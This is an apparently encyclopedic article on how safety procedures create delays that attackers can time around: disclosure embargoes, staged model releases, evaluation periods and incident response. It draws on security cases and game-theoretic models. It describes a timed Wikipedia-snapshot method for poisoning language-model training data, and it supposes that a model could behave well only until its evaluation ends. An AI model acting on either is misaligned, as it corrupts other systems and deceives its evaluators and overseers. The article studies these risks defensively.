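# Procedural Windows in AI Safety Processes and the Attackers Who Time Themselves Around Them

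## What a procedural window is

A procedural window is a period in which harm is possible and a safety procedure delays, limits or forbids the response. In a simple case, a night guard must walk through a warehouse every hour, on the hour, and the timetable hangs by the door. The rounds protect the building because a thief who stays long enough will meet the guard. But anyone who has read the timetable knows at five past two that the guard won't come for another fifty-five minutes.

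Police at Los Angeles International Airport had this problem on a larger scale. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal at all times, and Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that attackers can observe a fixed schedule and plan around it. In August 2007 the police began using a program to randomise where they set up road checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols.

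Developers of software and artificial intelligence (AI) also run safety procedures that take time. They keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a fix exists, give a powerful model to a few users before everyone else, test a model for a limited period before deciding whether to release it, and follow set steps after an attack or an accident. Any of these can hold defenders back while an attacker is free to act. Whether the attacker can make use of that depends on four conditions:

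1. Harm is possible now.
2. A procedure holds back the response.
3. The attacker can know or guess the timing.
4. Striking then pays better than striking at another time.

If the first two hold, there is *exposure*, whether or not anyone times an attack. If all four hold, there is a *timed attack*, meaning the attacker chose the moment because of the window. Defenders' own rules and dates are usually enough to establish exposure. Establishing a timed attack requires evidence about the attacker, or a pattern across many attacks that chance would not produce.

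A 2014 hijacking shows that a procedural window can clearly exist even when it is uncertain whether the attacker meant to exploit it. Early on Monday 17 February, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome took over the plane and landed it in Geneva at 6:02. No Swiss fighter escorted it, because the air force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends (Farhang and Grossklags, *When to Invest in Security?*, 2017). A spokesperson confirmed the closed airbases in The Journal's *No Swiss jets scrambled after hijacking... as airforce only works office hours* (2014). It is unclear whether the co-pilot chose the hour for this reason. Farhang and Grossklags call his motive uncertain and add that he had probably had many earlier opportunities, which fits a chosen moment and an arbitrary one equally well. If office hours come to about 40 of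 the 168 hours in a week, a hijacker who didn't consider the air force at all would still have found it on the ground about three times out of four. Switzerland put two jets on call around the clock from 31 December 2020, under a plan that had gone to parliament in 2009, according to AFP's *Swiss get 24/7 fighter jet protection* (2020).

### Measuring exposure

Let *a* be the time from which an attacker can act and *r* the time at which the response takes effect. The exposure is the difference between them, or zero if the response comes first:

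exposure = max(0, *r* − *a*)

In a hypothetical example, a researcher reports a flaw to the company that makes a program on 1 March, and the two agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until 30 May. On 10 April an attacker independently finds the same flaw and can use it. The company finishes testing its fix on 9 May but doesn't release it until 30 May, and one customer installs it on 6 June. For that customer, *a* is 10 April, *r* is 6 June, and the exposure is 57 days. If the attacker had not found the flaw until 20 June, the exposure would have been zero.

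The embargo accounts for only part of the 57 days. The customer was responsible for the last seven, between the publication of the fix and its installation. For the 21 days from 9 to 30 May, a finished fix existed and only the embargo kept it from customers. The 29 days before that are harder to attribute. Customers had no fix to install yet, but the embargo also kept the company from warning them, and some might have switched the program off if warned. The share of the exposure attributed to a procedure therefore depends on which response is being considered, and a figure for exposure means little unless that response is specified.

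Farhang and Grossklags use a closely related measure, drawn from an earlier idea called time-based security. It combines three times: protection time (how long the attacker needs to succeed), detection time (how long the defender needs to notice) and reaction time (how long the defender then needs to restore a safe state). Measured from the start of the attack, harm begins when the protection time runs out, and the response takes effect after the detection and reaction times have both passed. Exposure is therefore detection time plus reaction time minus protection time. Most of the procedures considered here lengthen the reaction time. In the hijacking, detection time was close to zero because the co-pilot told ground control, so the problem was entirely the reaction time.

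The difference between the two dates, *r* − *a*, measures how long a window lasts but not how much damage occurs during it. In *Crypto-Gram*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2000) describes a risk that grows as more people become able to exploit a flaw and shrinks as users install the patch. He wants defenders to reduce the area under the curve of that risk over time, which accounts for damage as well as duration.

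### What the term leaves out

Schneier used the term "window of exposure" for the whole period from when a flaw comes into existence until users have installed the patch. It has five phases: before discovery, after discovery, after the announcement, after someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and after the vendor issues a patch. A procedural window is narrower and excludes much of what Schneier's window includes.

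A flaw that no defender knows about is the clearest case that falls outside the definition. No procedure is delaying defenders, even if an attacker is already using the flaw. The harm may be severe, but no change to a rule about embargoes or approvals would have made the response happen sooner.

Ordinary slowness is not a procedural window either. Schneier mentions a series of credit card thefts in early 2000 that relied on a flaw in Microsoft's web server, for which a patch had existed for a year and a half. No rule required the victims to wait. Most late discoveries of break-ins don't involve a required wait either. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware incidents in a public database that gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days and ranged from 10 hours to 6 years. A workable test is whether a defender who was ready and willing could have responded sooner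 without breaking a rule. An administrator who keeps putting off an update could have, so that delay is ordinary slowness. If the administrator's employer allows updates only on the second Sunday of the month, the wait until that Sunday is a procedural window.

Finally, some delays harm nobody because no attacker can use them. A company may take two months to release a fix for a feature that no customer has switched on yet. The procedure delays the response, but the first condition is not met, so there is no exposure.

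### Two hard cases

An embargo may be so well kept that no outsider knows it exists. Until an attacker finds the flaw independently, *a* has not arrived and there is no exposure. Once one does, the embargo is a procedural window in the full sense. The attacker still cannot time an attack by it, since the third condition fails, so an attack in that period would be a coincidence. This applies only to outsiders, because everyone who takes part in the embargo knows when it ends. The embargo may also not stay secret. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, guidance from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, warns that an embargo is more likely to fail the more people it includes and the longer it lasts.

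A public schedule can also give an attacker little or no advantage. Suppose the warehouse keeps its goods in a safe that takes three hours to open. The guard still comes every hour, as the posted timetable says, and so always arrives before a thief can open the safe. There is no window. Or suppose the safe is weak, and the thief wants only to photograph one document, which takes a minute. The document is exposed between rounds, but about equally between any two of them, so knowing the timetable helps the thief little beyond avoiding the minute of the visit.

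A schedule's rule can be public while its timing stays secret. *Quasi-regular sequences and optimal schedules for security games* (Kempe, Schulman and Tamuz, 2016) studies a defender who moves between several targets and an attacker who knows the defender's strategy but not the random choices in it. The attacker gains in proportion to the time spent at a target, but gets nothing if the defender arrives before the attacker leaves. Under the same payoff rule, a thief who knows the warehouse guard's posted timetable can enter as the guard leaves and have almost 60 minutes. If the guard still comes exactly once an hour, but at a secret minute picked at random each evening, a thief who stays *t* minutes escapes with probability 1 − *t*/60, so the expected haul is *t*(1 − *t*/60) minutes' worth. The thief does best with *t* = 30, which gives 15, about a quarter of what the timetable allowed.

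The warehouse is still exposed under this last arrangement, but the thief gains nothing from timing because no moment is better than another. Making the rounds irregular would not help. Kempe and colleagues show that a defender who draws each visit independently at random can concede up to 4/e times the minimum, or about 47 per cent more, because random visits leave some long gaps. Regular rounds are fine for the warehouse owner as long as the starting minute stays secret. This matters for published safety rules, because an outsider can learn from many of them how long a procedure lasts but not when it began.

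### The four procedures

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it on an agreed date. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out who does what, and in slightly simplified form the steps are these:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Finder | Tells the vendor, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC |
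| Confirm | Vendor, coordinator | Check the report and rank it against others |
| Fix | Vendor | Writes a patch or finds a workaround |
| Test | Vendor, finder | Check that the fix works |
| Release | Vendor, finder, coordinator | Publish the fix and a description of the flaw |
| Install | Users of the software | Apply the fix to their own systems |

The users, who run the systems at risk, typically learn of the flaw only at the release. The exception is software that the vendor runs on its own servers. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that the vendor can install the fix there as soon as it is ready, without a public announcement.

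Some organisations that find flaws publish the deadlines they give to vendors. From 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a replacement in November 2026, saying that AI now lets attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. Three days later Anthropic, an AI developer, cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anyone can look up these limits, but an outsider who wants to time an attack by them still has to learn of the flaw and the date it was reported.

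*Staged release* means giving a model to selected users first and to others later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives as the standard example GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in steps in 2019. More recent staged releases give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. Restricting access protects defenders outside the first group from misuse of the model, but it also prevents them from using the model until a later stage.

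An *evaluation period* is the limited time in which a model is tested before a decision to release or use it. The large developers have policies that define levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one needs further safeguards or has to stay unreleased. Testers look for these capabilities. For instance, Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. A decision about safeguards may have to wait for the test results, and the closest scrutiny may end when testing does.

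*Incident response* starts after something has gone wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, as distinct from a flaw, which may not have hurt anybody yet. Responders have to notice, confirm and contain the incident, repair its cause, and report it to whoever has a right to know. The response delay is the time from the start of the incident to its containment. Part of that delay is ordinary slowness, and part can be procedure, for example when the engineer on duty needs a manager's approval to shut down a service.

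### Who the attackers may be

Criminals want money and can usually choose among many victims, so they may prefer whoever is slowest to respond at the time. States may have a particular target and be willing to wait for it. Insiders, such as employees, contractors or participants in an embargo, may know both that a window exists and when it closes. The 2014 hijacker, for example, was a member of the plane's crew. Pita and colleagues similarly designed the airport program to allow for several types of adversary with different abilities and budgets, since the police cannot tell in advance which type they face.

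In some accounts of AI risk, the attacker can be the model itself. A model that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave well until the evaluation ended. No human would need to plan anything, and the third condition would depend on what the model can infer about its own situation.

### Why the timing is predictable

A known timetable can help attackers, but defenders may have to commit to one. USC Viterbi, the engineering school whose researchers built the airport program, quotes the doctoral thesis behind it: police "have to commit to a policy", which their adversaries may then observe and exploit. The airport police could reduce this risk by randomising, because one command controlled all the checkpoints and dogs, and officers needed to know only their own posting for the day.

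No one is in command of an embargo among several companies. The participants are independent, their agreement is informal, and any of them may leave at any time. If one company publishes its fix a week early, attackers can study it and attack the other companies' customers, so all of them need the same date. CERT/CC's guidance therefore requires every embargo to have "an unambiguous date and time as its endpoint". The companies could not prepare a joint release for a secret or random date.

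People who must follow a rule also need to know it in advance. A deadline can speed up vendors' work only if they know about it beforehand, and Silvanovich names faster patching as one purpose of the old 90-day deadline. Deciding each case separately would make the timing harder to predict, but it takes staff. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that the parts of the policy that depend on negotiating with vendors are becoming unmanageable.

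## When it pays an attacker to wait

A published deadline is useful only to an attacker with a reason to wait for it. Waiting is risky because the defender may fix the flaw in the meantime, or someone else may find it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) works out when the likely gain from waiting outweighs that risk.

### A model of the choice

Their attacker holds what they call a resource, a working means of exploiting a flaw in a particular target's computers. In each period, say a year, the attacker sees what an attack would be worth and decides whether to use the resource or keep it. The decision depends on five quantities:

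- *Stakes* (*s*): what an attack would gain in the present period. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often higher or lower ones come up, but not when.
- *Stealth* (*S*): the probability that the resource still works next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence* (*P*): the probability that it still works next period if the attacker does not use it.
- *Discount rate* (*w*): what a gain of 1 next period is worth today, typically about 0.9.
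- *Threshold* (*T*): the lowest stakes at which the attacker strikes. This is the only quantity the attacker chooses.

Striking brings an average gain *G*(*T*), the mean of all stakes at or above the threshold, plus the value of perhaps still having the resource afterwards. Holding back brings only the chance of using it later. If *V* is the total value of the resource, then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)) × *wPV*

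and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

For example, suppose a die roll sets the stakes, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. An attacker who strikes on a 3 or higher has a 4/6 chance of striking on each roll and gains 4.5 per strike on average, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, which makes the resource worth 5.77. Striking on every roll gives 5.47, and waiting for a six gives 2.94. The attacker should wait on a one or two and strike on anything higher.

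Persistence changes the answer a good deal. In these figures from Axelrod and Iliev, stealth is always half of persistence:

| Persistence | Value if striking on any roll | Value if striking on 3 or more | Value if striking on 5 or more | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.85 | 3.41 | 2.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 2.93 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.77 | 4.58 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.50 | 7.33 | 4 |

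Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because an attacker who can probably strike again gives up little by striking now. Rare but very large stakes make waiting more worthwhile. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker in the first example should wait for an 8 or better, which comes up half the time.

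If the stakes never change, an attacker gains nothing by waiting and does best to strike as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev give thieves of credit card data as an example.

Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to four historical cases. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, relied on four flaws unknown to the software's makers. Someone might have found and fixed any of them, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently did use it early. Another case doesn't fit the model. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, when the model implies it should have saved that threat for something bigger.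 The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the event. For Chinese cyber espionage, for example, they suggest that either low persistence or high stealth might explain the timing.

### Patch dates and gaps in defence

An expected patch lowers persistence. Suppose an attacker learns that a fix will come out before the next period and that the target will install it at once. Persistence and stealth both fall to zero, and the formula reduces to *V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*). *V* is largest, at 3.5, when the attacker strikes whatever the die shows. An attacker who learns when an embargo ends therefore has a reason to strike before then, even when the stakes are low.

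Attackers also gain less by waiting when more people are searching for flaws. As a benchmark for persistence, Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding in 2014 that within three years other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which put persistence close to 1. They expected persistence to fall as more people looked for flaws, which would lead attackers to strike sooner. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI agents now let many parties find the same flaw independently and cheaply. If so, attackers gain less by waiting than they did in 2014.

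An upcoming gap in defence gives an attacker a reason to wait, because the stakes will be higher then. In the model, the attacker has no advance notice of high stakes, but a real attacker can foresee some gaps, such as public holidays.

Suppose an attacker can use a resource only once and would wait only a few days, so discounting hardly matters. Striking now gains *s*, striking later in a procedural gap gains *g*, and the resource survives until then with probability *p*. The attacker does better to wait if *pg* is greater than *s*. Say an attack is worth 4 on Wednesday and 6 on Saturday night, when nobody is watching, and *p* is 0.9. Waiting is then worth 5.4, so the attacker waits. Now suppose a patch comes out on Friday, and the target has an even chance of installing it that day. This lowers *p* to 0.45 and the value of waiting to 2.7, so the attacker strikes on Wednesday.

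### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves who had hacked into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept its dollars. US investigators attribute the theft to hackers working for North Korea. The timetable below combines the accounts in White and Lee's *The Lazarus heist* and The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

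| 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 4 Feb | Transfers begin at 20:36 | Morning; the Federal Reserve receives the orders | |
| Fri 5 Feb | Weekend | Open | Accomplices withdraw $22.7 million |
| Sat 6 Feb | Weekend; staff begin to uncover the theft | Weekend | Weekend |
| Mon 8 Feb | Late in the day, the bank asks Manila to freeze the money | Open | Lunar New Year holiday |
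| Tue 9 Feb | Open | Open | Nearly $58 million leaves the accounts in the morning |

The thieves had been in the bank's systems since January 2015, and their accomplices had opened accounts in Manila that May. According to White and Lee, the thieves seem to have needed the year to arrange escape routes for the money, so the calendar probably explains their choice of day but not the long wait. Rakesh Asthana, the security expert the bank called in, told White and Lee that the choice of Thursday night "has a very defined purpose", since it delayed discovery by almost three days. The thieves had also disabled the printer that recorded transfers, so they clearly wanted delay.

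Chance does not explain the timing well. The weekend in Dhaka begins every Thursday evening, but few of those weekends are followed by a Monday holiday in Manila. Even if there were ten a year, a thief picking a night at random would start on one of those Thursdays less than 3 per cent of the time.

The delay was also worth a great deal to the thieves. Most of the transfers failed by luck, because the Manila branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of an Iranian ship under sanctions, and the Federal Reserve's computers flagged it. Of the $81 million the thieves kept, about 70 per cent left the accounts after Bangladesh Bank had asked for a freeze. Somebody in Manila might have read the request in time on an ordinary Monday.

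Closed offices were the main obstacle, but a legal procedure also stood in the way. Philippine authorities told the bank it would need a court order to start reclaiming money that had already arrived.

### Attacks at night and on holidays

One well-planned theft is little evidence of how ordinary criminals behave. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, provides a much larger sample. Thin staffing at night is usually an ordinary cause of delay rather than a safety procedure, but it raises the same question of whether attackers notice when a response will be slow and act on it.

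Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Criminals deployed 88.1 per cent of ransomware outside business hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, in the victim's local time). Business hours make up only 50 of the 168 hours in a week, so about 70 per cent of deployments would have fallen outside them if attackers had ignored the clock. Per hour, deployments were about three times as frequent outside business hours as during them. In an overlapping set of 321 cases going back to January 2023, which also includes data theft and other break-ins, 37.1 per cent of attacks fell between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

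The evidence on weekends is weaker. Sophos found off-hours deployments spread almost evenly across the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. SecurityBrief reported a survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals in ten countries that put 52 per cent of ransomware incidents on weekends or holidays, when roughly 30 per cent would be expected by chance. Respondents may remember weekend incidents better than weekday ones, and some may count Friday night as the weekend. Their answers about staffing are probably more reliable, though they measure exposure rather than the timing of attacks. Some 78 per cent of organisations cut their security monitoring staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6 per cent had no cover outside business hours.

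Official warnings are based on a handful of cases. In August 2021 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported an increase in damaging ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends. CISA's *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021) lists three from that year. Attackers struck an energy company going into the Mother's Day weekend, a meat producer over Memorial Day, and a technology supplier over the Fourth of July, and they used the supplier to reach hundreds of other organisations. The agencies advised keeping security staff on call, but wrote only that criminals "may view" holidays as attractive and gave no count of attacks on ordinary days for comparison. CISA has since moved the advisory to its archive of material that may be out of date.

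### Reasons to doubt that attackers wait

Most attackers may strike as soon as they can. Axelrod and Iliev's own model gives that result for criminals whose stakes are constant, and Sophos concludes that attackers who get into a network are now "likely moving as fast as they can". ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours* describes investigations from 2017 to 2019 in which criminals usually left at least three days between the first malicious activity and the ransomware. The investigators would say only that some attackers "possibly" chose the hour on purpose. By 2025 the average time from break-in to ransom was 20 hours, up from 17 a year earlier, according to Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report*. Huntress, a security company, calls the increase a strategic choice. However, an attacker who finishes in 20 hours can wait for nightfall but rarely for a weekend, and certainly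 not for the end of an embargo.

Large-scale attackers may time their attacks according to their own costs and income rather than defenders' working hours. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which draws on two million attack signatures, describes bursts of activity separated by long quiet periods. An attacker's income falls as users patch, until building a new exploit becomes worth the effort.

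A peak at night also doesn't prove that attackers chose the night. If an employee opens a malicious message at 10 a.m. and the rest of the attack takes 17 hours, the encryption starts at 3 a.m. This can explain only part of the pattern, because phishing was the root cause of about 6 per cent of Sophos' cases. Stolen or guessed passwords were far more common, and attackers can use them at any hour.

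A more serious problem is that the 88 per cent covers only ransomware that criminals succeeded in deploying. If daytime staff interrupt more attacks before that stage, successful deployments will cluster at night even when attempts do not. Defenders would then be more exposed at night without any attacker having timed an attack.

The objection that attacks are automated is weaker than it looks. If break-ins happened at all hours, a program that encrypts files as soon as it gets in would also strike at all hours, producing the 70 per cent expected by chance. A criminal who sets the program to run at 2 a.m. has still chosen the time in advance.

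Time zones could matter more. When it is 10 a.m. in Moscow, it is 2 or 3 a.m. in New York, so attackers keeping office hours in Russia would hit American victims at night without meaning to. *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* (Paganini, 2026) reports an analysis of 16,699 posts from the websites where ransomware groups name their victims. About 84 per cent appeared from Monday to Friday, and half appeared between 15:00 and 23:00 UTC, which the analysts attribute to people working in Eastern Europe, the Balkans or Russia.

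But those eight hours run from late morning to early evening in New York. If the groups attacked during the same hours they post, they would strike American victims during the working day, which would make Sophos' pattern hard to explain for those victims. Posting is a separate job from breaking in, and different people may do it, so the time-zone explanation remains possible, but the posts give it little support.

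### Telling choice from coincidence

It would be most useful to know when each attacker became able to strike. Investigators can often estimate this, for example from when the intruder gained control of the accounts that run the network. If attackers who are ready at 10 a.m. wait until night while those who are ready at 10 p.m. strike at once, they are choosing the hour. If the delay is the same whenever they become ready, attacks peak at night without the attackers choosing the hour. An average or median delay across all cases can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show whether the delay depends on the hour at which attackers became ready.

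Comparing countries with different calendars would help too. Canada and the United States share time zones but celebrate Thanksgiving about six weeks apart, so a group that targets holidays should favour different dates in the two countries. A group that merely follows its own working week would attack on the same days in Bangladesh, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, as in countries with a Saturday and Sunday weekend. Either comparison would have to include attacks that defenders stopped early, or the selection problem would return.

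The best way to test whether attackers are timing themselves around a published rule is to look at what happens when the rule changes. If an organisation moves its regular date and the attacks move with it, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

The clearest case in AI development involves a published schedule. Developers often train language models on text from Wikipedia. The site forbids programs from copying its live pages, so developers use snapshots, complete copies that its parent organisation, Wikimedia, releases at regular intervals. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether someone could slip malicious text into a page just before the snapshot reached it. Volunteer editors might remove the text within minutes, but it would stay in the snapshot and reach every model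 trained on that copy.

The timing was easy to predict. Wikimedia took snapshots of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot ran for nearly a day and went through the pages in a fixed order, at a pace that changed little between snapshots, and Wikimedia published the progress live. Carlini and colleagues could use this to predict when a snapshot would reach a given page, usually to within about 30 minutes. Because they had no exact record of the true times, they allowed about another 30 minutes, which gave an attacker a margin of an hour.

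Carlini and colleagues then measured how quickly editors undo changes, using edit history from January 2021 to June 2022. About 32 per cent of reversals took longer than an hour. An attacker can fail by editing after the snapshot, or by editing so early that somebody undoes the change first. Allowing for both, they estimated that malicious edits could have reached the snapshot on 6.5 per cent of English pages. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more vulnerable because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

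Carlini and colleagues call the 6.5 per cent figure conservative, partly because it assumes a single attempt per page. They also concede that they picked the best moment with hindsight, and that an attacker would be unlikely to reach the figure in practice because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans abusers. But an attacker would need far less, since earlier experiments had altered a model's behaviour by corrupting 0.01 per cent of its training data or less.

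Their figures also give a rough estimate of how much timing helps the attacker. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, and snapshots came about every 365 hours. A malicious edit made at a random time would still be live at the next snapshot about 0.7 per cent of the time. Timing the edit raises that to at least 6.5 per cent, about nine times as much.

This demonstrated only that the attack was feasible. Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia and knew of no real attack that had poisoned a training set on this scale. An attacker might also have preferred another method in the same paper that needs no timing. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone can buy the expired ones. For less than $60 a year, a buyer could control 0.01 per cent of the images in every later download of such a collection.

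Carlini and colleagues proposed countering the timed edits by either copying the pages in random order or holding each snapshot back before release while trusted editors' corrections were still applied to it. Editors would catch 90 per cent of malicious edits if they had a day to review them, up from 50 per cent with five minutes. Neither change would stop an edit subtle enough to pass review, and pages with few readers would remain easier targets.

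Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The maintainers of six image collections have since added digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped image. Carlini and colleagues report no similar change to the Wikipedia snapshots, and it is unclear whether Wikimedia has altered the schedule since.

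## Why flaws are kept secret until they are fixed

An embargo keeps a warning from the people whose systems are at risk. Its supporters accept this because publishing a flaw before a fix exists would also tell attackers about it, and they can usually act sooner than users. According to Landolt and colleagues, secrecy is the better choice when attackers do not yet know the flaw, the fix will be ready before they find it, and users can install the fix before attackers use it to work out what the flaw was.

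### Three premises and their objections

Someone who finds a flaw can rarely check whether an attacker already knows about it, so the first premise, that attackers don't, depends on how hard the flaw was to find. That premise was reasonable when finding a flaw took weeks of expert work. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who once led security for the Go programming language, argues that it no longer is. Valsorda thinks language models now match almost any security researcher, and attackers can run them too. Valsorda concedes in a footnote that models anyone can download are still one to three months behind. If only the newest restricted model can find a flaw, the premise may hold for about that long.

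The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw, reported by the security analyst Himanshu Anand, that let anyone get goods from an online store for free. The vendor told him that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Their reports show that the flaw was easy to find, though not that a thief had found it, since all ten were honest. Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet.

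The second premise, that the fix will come first, depends on how quickly the vendor works, and an embargo can slow that work down. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, describes this problem in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. During an embargo, maintainers can't put the fix in the public code, run it through the usual automatic tests or ask the community to review it, because any of these would reveal the flaw. They also have to keep track of who knows about which flaw. Bressers adds that finding flaws now takes little effort while fixing them still takes a lot, so reports pile up faster than volunteers can deal with them.

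The third premise concerns what happens after the embargo. Landolt and colleagues write that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours, and Anand did it in 30 minutes with a language model's help. This is a serious problem, but it has little to do with how long the embargo should be, because a patch that attackers can take apart in half an hour is about as dangerous on day 7 as on day 90. Whether defenders can prepare before the release matters more. The security company Semgrep, for example, had about a day's notice of one flaw in November 2026 and used the time to add protections to its product and write warnings to customers, according to Space Rogue's *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026).

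### How a deadline moves a vendor

Even a vendor that could fix a flaw quickly may not want to, because speed costs money and customers bear most of the harm from a late fix. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator, acting in the public interest, who first decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and a vendor who then decides when to release a patch, knowing the coordinator's decision. If left alone, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and the coordinator can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy.

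A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a fix that takes *t* days costs the vendor 3,600/*t*, so halving the time doubles the cost. Customers lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker may find it independently, and 16 a day if it is public but unfixed. The vendor bears only a quarter of those losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation.

With no deadline, the vendor minimises 3,600/*t* + *t*/4, where *t* is the number of days it takes to fix the flaw, and finishes in 120 days. The best time for society is 60 days, which minimises 3,600/*t* + *t*. If the coordinator publishes the flaw at once, the vendor minimises 3,600/*t* + 4*t* and hurries to finish in 30 days.

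| Policy | Fix ready on day | Cost of fixing | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| 20-day deadline | 30 | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 90-day deadline | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| No deadline | 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

Under the 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes exactly on time, because it would lose 4 and gain only about 1 for each day it was late. The 20-day deadline is too short. The vendor finishes on day 30, just as it would have if the coordinator had published the flaw at once, and customers spend ten days exposed to a public flaw with no fix.

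The best deadline changes with the threat. If attackers start finding flaws on their own more often, and customers' losses while a flaw is secret rise from 1 a day to 4, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. If AI also cuts the cost of fixing to a quarter, it falls to 15 days.

But Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period of secrecy doesn't always produce a better patch. And when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature, it can be best to publish the flaw before the patch exists.

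The model fits companies better than volunteers. A volunteer maintainer has no sales to lose and no budget for hiring help, so a deadline does less to speed up the fix and may expose users when it runs out.

### Rescorla's doubt

Arora and colleagues assume someone has already found a flaw. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questions whether researchers should look for flaws and publish them at all.

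Rescorla imagines a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they attack users who haven't installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again, and it does no harm. But with probability *p* an attacker finds it. The attacker then exploits it privately for a while, at a cost of *C*priv, until defenders notice and publish a fix, after which *C*pub follows as before. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

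*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If *C*pub is 100 and *C*priv is 20, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 83 per cent.

To estimate that chance, Rescorla studied 1,391 flaws in a US government database. If researchers were using up the flaws in a piece of software, they should find fewer as it aged. Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. On the most favourable reading of the data, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, but Rescorla could not rule out that the number of remaining flaws was not shrinking at all. In that case, the chance of finding any particular flaw again would be tiny.

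Even if someone will eventually find every flaw, reporting one now is not necessarily worthwhile, because harm later is better than harm now. If future costs are discounted at 3 per cent a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would be at least about 12 per cent more costly than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, it would have to be about 52 per cent more costly.

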